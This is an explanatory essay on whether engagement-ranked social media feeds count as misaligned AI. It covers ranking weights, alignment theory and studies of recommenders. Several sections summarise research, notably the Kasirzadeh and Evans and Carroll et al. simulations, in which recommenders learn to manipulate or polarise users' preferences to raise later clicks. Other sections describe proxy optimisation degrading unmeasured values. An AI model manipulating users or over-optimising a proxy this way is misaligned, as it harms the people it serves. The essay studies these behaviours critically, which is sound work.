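# Engagement-ranked feeds: misaligned AI, or AI that did what its operators asked?

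## How a feed is ranked and who sets its goal

A social media feed is the list of posts, photos and videos that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Early feeds mostly put the newest posts first. The large platforms now use software called a recommender, or ranker, to choose and order the items each user sees. Most rankers work mainly by predicting engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits.

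Critics blame engagement-ranked feeds for harms ranging from clickbait to political polarisation. AI safety writers often cite these feeds as a real-world example of misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from the ones people wanted it to have. Another view is that the ranking systems did roughly what the companies asked, so the blame belongs to the companies and their incentives. Judging between these views requires knowing which parts of a feed people decide and which parts a model learns from data.

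### From thousands of posts to one screen

Ranking starts with a set of candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code X released in 2025, found that the software gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the For You timeline. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts the user has already seen. Other platforms do much the same. Facebook (2021) described layers of models that narrow thousands of posts to a few hundred, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 700 posts before the fuller ranking. A careful prediction for every available post would take too long, so a simpler, faster model makes the shortlist and a more careful one puts it in order.

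The compute-intensive model estimates how likely this user is to react to each post, and in which ways. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that it bases these estimates on how similar users behaved towards similar posts (Narayanan (2023), *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*). Past behaviour is by far the most useful evidence because there is so much of it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. In the documentation for its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its model predicts, including likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking, as well as muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta says the Facebook feed uses more than 100 prediction models, some of which draw on surveys that ask users whether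 a post was "worth your time".

These forecasts are not very good for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. But across millions of users, small differences in probability add up to large differences in the audiences that posts get.

A list of fifteen probabilities is not yet an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

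Score = Σ (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

The software then orders the posts roughly from the highest score to the lowest. It makes a few adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, and inserts advertisements.

### What a weight does

Suppose a feed ranks two posts and counts only likes and comments. The numbers in this example are invented. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

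| Weight on a comment | Score of post A | Score of post B | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | tie |
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | B |

The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in every row. The order flips at a weight of 3, where B's advantage in comments (3 × 0.02) equals A's advantage in likes (0.06). People chose the weight, while the model learned the four probabilities.

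Real weights are further apart than these. X published its own in August 2026, and the technical blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) lists the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same 40-to-1 ratio between a copied link and a like. With X's weights, and counting comments as replies, post B would score 0.17 and post A 0.10. If there were also a 0.1% chance that this user would report B (another invented number), B's score would fall to −0.064 and A would rank higher.

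According to the blog post, each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded from the size of the weight on reports. Reports are so rare that without a very large weight they would hardly affect the score.

A ranking system's objective is the quantity it is built or trained to maximise, and in a feed of this kind it depends heavily on the weights. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all thirty weights had a default value of zero because X kept the working values elsewhere. The researchers could therefore see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded, and they list what the system was set to maximise among the questions the release left unanswerable.

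Engineers used to set much more of the ranking by hand. In EdgeRank, Facebook's formula from about 2010, they manually set how much a photo counted relative to text, and they wrote another formula for how close two users were. X now says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, and that it leaves relevance to a model trained on users' histories. People still set the weights and a handful of multipliers, such as a 25% discount on posts from strangers, and they keep adjusting the weights. Mick, a user who follows X's code releases, records in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps.

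### Tests and launches

According to Twitter's documentation, as quoted on the website *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally to the average score. After that it "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics".

Adjustments of this kind depend on experiments. In an A/B test, a company gives a random sample of users a new version of the ranking, keeps a control group on the old version, and compares the two. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a feed change meant to get people to post more. The engineers tuned one parameter in tests on readers. For the simpler of their two models, they picked the value that produced no detectable change in the readers' own engagement, then launched the model with that setting. The number of creators who stayed active rose by 5.26%, and "viral actions" on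 mobile rose by 4.99%. The engineers had decided beforehand which measures should rise and which only had to hold steady, and they used the experiment to find a setting that met those goals.

Managers then decide whether to release a change to everyone. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a common practice of tracking a "top-line metric" and favoring changes that improve it. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A manager with such a target has an obvious reason to approve a change that raises engagement, and little reason to look for effects that the test did not measure. Some companies automate part of this process with algorithms that run the tests and adjust the system based on the results. In those cases, people choose the metric instead of the individual weights.

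A/B tests miss some effects. Most are too short to catch a user who enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it was a waste of time. Harm to society is even harder to detect, as Narayanan explains, because an A/B test relies on the assumption that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have. If a new ranking makes public debate worse, it does so for the control group too, and for people who have never opened the app. The test measures only the difference between the groups, which can be close to zero however large the damage.

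Platforms have tried to measure broader outcomes, such as well-being, life satisfaction and polarisation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which collects the experience of several companies, reports that these usually show no statistically significant change, even in fairly large and long experiments. Ranking may have little effect on them, or individual-level experiments may be the wrong way to measure it. The paper gives some support to the second explanation, since many publishers report effects of ranking that such experiments do not capture. Either way, a manager about to approve a launch will normally have a clear figure for engagement but no usable figure for the broader outcomes.

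### The chain of delegation

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal's interests when the principal cannot fully observe or direct the agent. A feed depends on a chain of these relationships. Users and shareholders rely on executives, executives give a team a metric to improve, the team writes a ranking formula, and the formula uses a learned model.

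Users and shareholders want different things, which creates a conflict at the top of the chain. Users let the company choose what they read, and they cannot check how well it chooses because they never see the posts that the ranker passed over. Shareholders want a return on their investment, most of which comes from advertisers. Executives who favour revenue over users' interests therefore fail the users while serving the shareholders well. Companies tend to deny that they make this trade-off. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked on policy at Instagram, describe the company's goal as "user value" rather than the longest possible time on the platform.

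Even if executives sincerely want a feed to be valuable to users, they still have to give their engineers something to measure. Engagement is attractive mainly because it can be measured for each post, whereas value to the user can't. It serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. But a proxy can diverge from what it replaces, so a team may meet its quarterly target with a change that users come to regret.

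The formula can in turn fail to capture what the team wanted. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely a user was to click, which rewarded catchy titles whether or not the content was worthwhile. Yahoo, Facebook and other companies responded by adding "dwell time", the time a user spends on a page before returning to the feed. Dwell time was harder to game, but Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait and increase addiction. The weight Facebook gave to reshares also had unexpected results, and the company later reduced it.

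The model comes last, and it can pick up patterns that nobody asked for. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the pictures advertising films seemed to vary with the viewer's race. For instance, Black users saw two minor Black characters in the picture for a film. Netflix replied that it did not ask its members about race. Narayanan observes that the users and Netflix could both be right, because viewing habits differ enough between groups for a model to infer something close to race from them.

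When a feed favors angry posts, it is not always clear whether to blame the model or the people who set its goal. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI), argues that X's owner has no need to order a political slant, since the model has already learned that anger keeps people on the platform. If the formula gives points for replies and angry posts get them, a model that predicts those replies correctly has done its job, even if the result looks like a failure of the model. One could equally blame the people who gave an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one, or those above them who made engagement the target.

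### Aligned with whom?

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Korinek and Balwit call the entity that creates, runs and controls an AI system its operator. For a feed, the operator is the company. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects.

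Externalities separate the two. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. Factory smoke is the textbook example. If a feed coarsens politics, some of the harm falls on citizens who have no account and no say in the feed's design. A ranker can therefore have perfect direct alignment and still do harm.

Korinek and Balwit also distinguish three steps at which delegation to an AI system can fail. The principal has to identify the right goal, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. In their example of a failure at the last step, a developer named Ted wants his résumé-screening software to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the data reflect past biased decisions, and the system uses names, addresses and schools as stand-ins for race, much as Netflix's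 model may have done with viewing habits. The hiring decisions come out biased. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment because Ted was trying to avoid this result.

Whether the software was misaligned depends on what Ted wanted. If he had been indifferent to bias, the same software making the same decisions would have been in line with his goals, and the failure would have been a social one. The social network example likewise depends on whether the developer is dismayed by the harm or continues anyway. Judging a feed therefore requires evidence of what its operator wanted as well as what it did to its users.

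Ted's goal is easy to identify because he is one person with one stated aim. A platform company has shareholders, executives and product teams, so "the operator's goal" could mean the return the shareholders expect, the mission the executives announce or a number on a team's dashboard, such as comments. A ranker that raises comments by 5% is aligned with that number, but it may not be aligned with the mission, and the shareholders may not know for years whether they benefited.

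Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the rankers raised engagement. The disagreement is over whether the problem came from a model that learned something nobody intended, from a formula or target that poorly represented what executives wanted, or from the goals that executives and shareholders had all along.

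## The view that feeds are a working case of misaligned AI

The best-known statement of this view comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted by zdgroff (2021) in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Russell discusses algorithms that companies design to maximise clicks. He thinks such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by finding items they already like, because it is easier to supply predictable users with things to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme increases clicks. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and adds that the code "had a helping hand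 from some humans".

The argument, as usually told, makes three independent claims: clicks and viewing time were bad things to maximise, the algorithms learned to raise them by changing people, and nobody wanted the results. The last claim is more explicit in the retellings than in Russell's passage. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast interviewed Russell in 2020, introduced the YouTube version of the story with the comment "This isn't something we wanted". Quanta Magazine wrote the same year that YouTube's engineers "probably didn't intend to radicalize humanity". The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, told listeners that the algorithms had learned to increase viewing time by changing users' beliefs and values. He took this from a summary of Russell's book that drew on another summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

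Part of Quanta's evidence was the experience of one researcher, who watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies and then got recommendations for white supremacist rants. The same researcher found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. If that was typical, YouTube was offering people more extreme material than they had chosen. It doesn't follow that their tastes changed, much less that the software had learned to change them. In an interview summarised by getAbstract, Russell calls social media the clearest proof that misaligned AI is already causing harm. He describes systems that learned to promote clickbait, headlines that people tap on and then dislike, which doesn't require any change in people's tastes.

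### Why obedience is no defence

Russell would agree with a defender who said that these systems did what the companies asked, but he thinks this is what is wrong with them. Most AI research follows what he calls the standard model, in which people state an objective and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. Nothing in the model requires the objective to be good for anyone, so a machine can do harm by achieving it, just as King Midas suffered from getting his wish that everything he touched turn to gold.

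The machine has no way to detect that its objective is wrong. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Russell told 80,000 Hours that two popular kinds of reinforcement learner contain no representation of their objective. The reward shapes them during training, but they cannot check whether it was the right one. Russell had just revised the opening chapters of the textbook to reject the standard model, although the technical chapters still relied on it.

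Writing the objective more carefully would help only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which nearly always leave something out. People who sign an incomplete contract can expect a court to fill the gaps later, with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible", and that designers should plan for a permanent gap between what people want and what the system pursues.

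Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Feeds already learn from behaviour on an enormous scale, but without this uncertainty. A ranker that gives points for a click does so whether or not the user was glad to have clicked, while Russell insists on distinguishing what people do from what they prefer. Russell also wants machines to learn "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's own preferences may change. Someone might object to a feed changing their politics, for example, even if they would be happy for a good argument to do so.

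Russell is concerned with the preferences of people in general, so his standard is close to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment. A ranker doesn't meet that standard just by doing what the company asked. Pointing out that it did what the company asked is a better reply to the claim that nobody wanted the results. If executives understood what maximising engagement would do and chose it anyway, then unlike Midas, they knew what they were asking for.

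### How an incomplete objective helps and then harms

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the Midas story mathematically. It calls content recommendation "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of the harm caused by the gap between what people can specify and what they want.

In the model, a designer wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer can act only through a machine whose objective includes only some of these attributes. The machine keeps increasing this proxy as far as the limits allow. Since the omitted attributes add nothing to its score, it will reduce them by any amount for a small gain in the included ones.

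Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The designer values the sum:

U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents with the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and quality into the proxy, so the machine maximises their sum, A + B. Suppose the feed begins in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The table below applies these formulas to a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

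| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (A + B) | Total value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table, while total value rises by 4 and then falls by more than it gained. Anyone who judged the project by its first results would have called it a success. Total value later falls because the trade-off between revenue and diversity worsens. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. By the late stage, it reduces diversity by seven times as much, and the machine still makes the trade. The final step adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.86 off the total.

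Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their stronger result is that, under two further conditions, the designer can end up arbitrarily badly off whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the table, the floor of zero keeps the final loss small. How far a feed could lower a real community's well-being is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

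One remedy is to stop optimising early. In the table, a designer who stopped partway would have had the best possible outcome, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the model when discussing limits on how strongly a system optimises. Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The designer picks the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they need, lets the machine make a modest improvement, and then picks again. Hadfield-Menell said in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, that proxies used this way provide "local directions of improvement" and need not define what the designer wants in the long run.

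The outcome in the model is best when the designer can also hold the remaining attributes fixed. Starting from the first row, the designer could have the machine balance revenue against diversity until both reach 5, which brings the total to 18. Doing the same with quality and well-being brings the total to 20, where the process stops. But the second step requires measuring well-being, which the designers left out because they had no good measure of it. Real companies revise their proxies, as X does with its weights, but revisions meant to improve platform metrics do nothing for an attribute that those metrics omit.

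The model also assumes that the designer cares about diversity and well-being. For an operator who cared only about revenue and quality, the proxy column would be the total, and it rises from 2 to 14.14 without ever falling. The feed and the loss to the community would be the same, but the loss would be an externality rather than a mistake.

### Did the rankers learn to change people?

Russell's most alarming claim, that feeds change their users, has the weakest evidence. zdgroff challenged it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepting that a sophisticated enough system would manipulate its users but doubting that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argues, so any gain from it would be too small to detect against the noise in the data and the much larger gain from showing people what they would click on today. zdgroff also distinguishes new preferences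 from new information. A recommender has a reason to introduce someone to a YouTube channel, since they may well click on its later videos, but they may still want the same things as before.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for extreme recommendations. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it. Another commenter, SamClarke, objected that it doesn't matter whether a model "intends" to radicalise anyone. reallyeli then asked, without referring to intent, whether training would have produced a different recommender if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people's views were. reallyeli guessed that it would not, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

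On the other side, a commenter called nora argued that if preferences are malleable and algorithms are powerful enough to detect this, there is strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell describes. A recommender that gives up one percentage point of click probability on a single post to shift a user's tastes makes up the loss if each of the next 1,000 recommendations becomes 0.001 percentage points more likely to get a click. This gives the argument some support, because it means manipulation could increase total clicks even if people are hard to change. But to learn to manipulate users, the system would have to detect a tiny increase in clicks among ordinary fluctuations and trace it to a post it showed long before. A ranker that scores each post by the predicted reactions to that post, as X's formula does, doesn't count later clicks.

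Some systems do look further ahead. Another commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, using a method that allows some planning. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, describe optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend and mention work by YouTube and Meta.

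Whether a short-sighted ranker is safe depends on how it was trained. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a system has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive stays hidden if the learning method would never lead the system to act on it, for instance because training ignores later effects. To test whether a second layer of training could lead a system to act on such an incentive, they ran several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the performance measure was the same. A company that tests versions of its ranking and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something loosely similar.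 But most such tests are short, and the simulation had user drift built in, so it can't show how much people would really change.

Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders more directly. In their simulation, users' tastes shift in response to what the recommender shows, and users with certain tastes behave less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. A "myopic" recommender maximised immediate engagement. A second used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise engagement over time, and a third did the same with a penalty for shifting tastes. The researchers then judged the items each user had chosen by three standards: the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

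| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items that had slightly negative value by their earlier tastes. The myopic recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, and it had no incentive to. This is a reason not to treat a change in users as proof that a system learned to change them.

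The result shows that the mechanism can work. It is little evidence of how common the mechanism is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, omitted this caution in a news item and reported that the study had revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate their users.

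*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source each time. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Based on research into polarisation, the simulation made users more attached to their own side whenever they saw material from the other. The recommender learned to exploit this after using roughly the first quarter of the session to find out a user's politics. In the next quarter it showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they mostly ignored, and for the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse to right-wing users and did not use the tactic on the centrist.

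This is a clear demonstration of a system learning to change people for later gain. Yet a crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find that worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. The result also supports zdgroff's point about the size of the gains, since manipulation earned few extra clicks even in a simulation built to reward it. The strategy also looks nothing like the pattern that people reported on YouTube, where recommendations went further in the direction the viewer was already heading. A different model of polarisation might have produced that pattern, so the predictions of these simulations depend heavily on their designers' assumptions about people. *Reactive Users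 vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much.

Evidence from real platforms is scarcer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted and altered users' feeds, and users were still more engaged after the campaign ended. So a deployed recommender can turn a temporary change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the campaign started the change and the recommender adapted to it, which is closer to reallyeli's self-reinforcing cycle than to Russell's account. None of this work shows a deployed ranker choosing posts because they would make people more predictable.

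zdgroff suggested an experiment that would help: give one group a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group has become easier to predict. As reallyeli replied, a positive result still wouldn't reveal why the algorithm chose what it did. For that, one would have to offer it a choice between a post that is likely to get a click and a post that is less likely to get one but polarises the people who do click.

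### What remains without manipulation

Russell's complaint about the objective doesn't depend on feeds changing people's tastes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, nobody's tastes change, and the designer still ends up worse off. Clickbait wastes people's time whether or not it changes them. Researchers can also study the gap between engagement and value directly. Myers, in *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, describes work at Stanford that measures how far what algorithms amplify differs from what people value.

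Several other uses of the example also remain valid. Vendrov and Nixon argue that aligning recommenders is good practice for aligning more advanced AI, because the two share technical problems and recommenders are so widely deployed that researchers would quickly find out what works. Their argument requires only that today's objectives are poor. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast, stimulating content. The paper proposes limiting how far and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline. Such limits make sense if feeds influence people by accident.

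If the algorithm only gave people what they clicked on, that weakens the argument from feeds to future AI more. After describing the harm, Russell asks readers to imagine "what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do". The question is frightening if a simple algorithm has already learned, without anyone's help, to reach its goal by influencing how people think. Otherwise, the case looks more like a badly designed bonus scheme. It is still a warning about powerful optimisers with poor objectives, but not evidence that such systems find strategies their designers never thought of.

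The claim that nobody wanted the results becomes harder to defend too. Engineers could easily have failed to foresee a strategy that the software found on its own, but it takes much less foresight to predict that a system rewarded for clicks will favour whatever gets clicked, including clickbait and outrage. Hadfield-Menell told Quanta that "a lot of engineers have made mistakes" about the incentives they give their systems. Some surely did, but their employers may have had other reasons to carry on. Rosenstein (2026), one of the engineers who created Facebook's like button, had hoped it would help friends connect. *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* blames what followed on "economic misalignment", because addiction was more profitable than connection. On this account, the engineers had good intentions but didn't decide what the company would reward.

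## The view that feeds did what their operators asked

A rival view starts from how the companies make their money. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, described a study that found X's feed out of line with its users' values. Its author then asked readers whether alignment research had only ever been about "making AI aligned with its corporate controllers". If so, a feed that earns money for its owner is a success. The argument for that conclusion runs:

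1. The companies wanted engagement, because engagement earns advertising revenue.
2. They therefore made engagement the objective of their rankers.
3. The rankers raised engagement.
4. Most of the harm fell on people other than the companies.
5. So the rankers served their operators, and the failure lies in the incentives that made engagement worth pursuing.

This view blames the companies more than Russell's account does, and the software less. Midas regretted his wish because he suffered the consequences himself. A platform company keeps the revenue while other people bear most of the harm, so it has much less reason for regret. Better alignment techniques wouldn't have helped, since a ranker that followed the executives' wishes more closely would have raised engagement further.

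However, the rankers served their operators only if the operators would have accepted the harm to get the engagement. A company can want engagement, get it, and still think the harm outweighs it, whether out of conscience or fear of regulators.

### Mark and his recommender

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of a story about a developer named Mark. In both, he builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version he finds this out and "does not change course". They class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it while imposing large externalities on society. In the other he is "dismayed", and the story illustrates a difficulty of direct alignment, because Mark chose too narrow a goal and got side effects he hadn't expected.

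Real executives may well be dismayed by the polarisation and keep the system anyway. Korinek and Balwit don't discuss that case, but they say that one can work out an agent's goals from its actions. By that standard, a Mark who regrets the polarisation and keeps the system has shown that he prefers more engagement with polarisation to less engagement without it. This inference is weaker if his options were limited. If his board would have replaced him for cutting engagement, his choice is evidence of the board's goals as much as his own. Before he found out about the polarisation, he had made no choice about it, so the only way to say what he wanted then is to ask what he would have done if he had known.

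The example assumes that Mark set engagement as the goal, that his system caused the polarisation, that he knew, and that he did nothing. All of these points are in dispute for real companies. The name suggests Mark Zuckerberg, but each point needs its own evidence in his case, such as internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

Even the claim that feeds are socially misaligned needs support. Because people disagree about a lot, Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned only when it goes against a preference that society generally shares. Most people would agree that a feed shouldn't serve toxic material to children, but they agree much less about how much angry political argument is too much.

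### A public service that advertising pays for

In *@elonmusk and @twitter* (Brookings, 2022), Bullock and Korinek apply the distinction to Twitter. Writing while Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company, they argue that the public debate about free speech missed the problem, which was the recommender's goal.

In their account, media companies have a public role and a private one. The public role is to select and organise information so that a society can keep up with events. Making money from this is hard, because people can pass news on freely and publishers can't easily keep it from those who haven't paid. Media companies therefore earn only a small part of the value they create, mostly by selling advertising alongside the news. The private role is to bring in this revenue.

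Newspapers had the same conflict, but editors and journalists also had professional norms about checking facts and choosing what was newsworthy. Social media companies gave the editor's job to recommenders that mainly optimize for engagement, which correlates closely with advertising revenue. The companies have since hired tens of thousands of moderators to remove the worst posts. But the posts that come closest to breaking the rules often get the strongest reactions, and the recommender can still promote them.

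Bullock and Korinek conclude that Twitter's recommender "seems to be in direct alignment", since it is very good at keeping users on the platform, but that it also pollutes public debate. Its success at raising engagement is evidence for the third premise, but doesn't show that the owners wanted engagement. Musk had said that buying Twitter "is not a way to make money". If he meant it, a ranker that maximised revenue might not have been aligned with its new owner.

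### O'Reilly's evidence from Amazon

In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) argue that the harm done by search engines, recommenders and social media "was never an engineering issue", and blame financial incentives instead. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher, and his co-authors include the economist Mariana Mazzucato. They argue that platforms first used their algorithms to help users, then reprogrammed them to increase profits when growth slowed. They expect AI companies to face the same temptation. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that the AI industry has since begun to copy social media by making money from users' attention, and that OpenAI's search feature and browser started a race to collect data for advertising.

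Their data come from product searches on Amazon. The advertised products that shoppers clicked on most were, on average, 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms for quality, price and popularity. *Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) reports that four of the top five search results are typically advertisements, and that prominent products get more clicks even when they cost more or have worse ratings. O'Reilly and his co-authors think shoppers learned to trust the top of the page when the best products were there, and that Amazon now sells that trust to advertisers. In the last quarter of 2023, Amazon's online sales grew 9% from a year earlier, its income from seller services 20%, and its advertising sales 27%.

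Amazon replied that the research "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses". It said it labels every advertisement as sponsored, many of its advertising services don't appear in the store, and sales by independent sellers are growing faster than its own. The last point partly explains the growth figures, because income from seller services would then grow faster than Amazon's own sales even if Amazon never raised its fees. It doesn't explain why the popular advertisements were more expensive and ranked lower.

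Removing the advertisements might not make shoppers better off. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) used data on Amazon searches, purchases and advertising bids to estimate the effects of removing them. Consumers and sellers could gain if Amazon kept its commission the same, but they would lose if it reset the commission to suit itself, as a company might if it could no longer profit from its market power through advertising.

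Engineers didn't cause the problem at Amazon, which had a ranking by quality, price and popularity and sold the places above it. Feeds have no underlying ranking by value to the user, because companies have no good measure of that value. Even a company that cared only about its users would have an engineering problem. O'Reilly and colleagues say that social media platforms promoted addictive content "at any cost to user health", but they offer no figures for this like the ones they have for Amazon. Their "never" is therefore too strong for feeds, though incentives may still explain most of what happened.

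### Why the company wants more of your time than you do

Advertising brings in more than 97% of Meta's revenue, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*. Advertisers are the paying customers, and what they buy is users' attention. Users pay no money, but they do pay what economists call an attention price, which is the time they spend looking at advertisements. On Facebook, roughly one item in eight is an advertisement. For any group of users:

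Advertising revenue = price of attention × advertising load × time per user × number of users

Other things being equal, a company that sells advertising earns four times as much from someone who uses its app for four hours a day as from someone who uses it for one. If it charged a flat monthly fee instead, it would earn the same from both. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to lengthen people's visits even when the extra hours don't benefit them.

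Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model that choice. A platform sets the "addictiveness" of its service, for example through notifications or endless scrolling. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but anyone who has joined gets more out of each additional hour and so stays longer. In one version of the model, a user who spends *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* gets:

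Benefit = 1 − e^−(a − d)

Suppose that each hour on the feed replaces other activities worth 0.2 to the user. They stop after d + 1.61 hours, when a little more time on the feed would be worth no more than what it replaces.

| Addictiveness | Hours a day | Benefit | Cost of the time | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
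| 2.39 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

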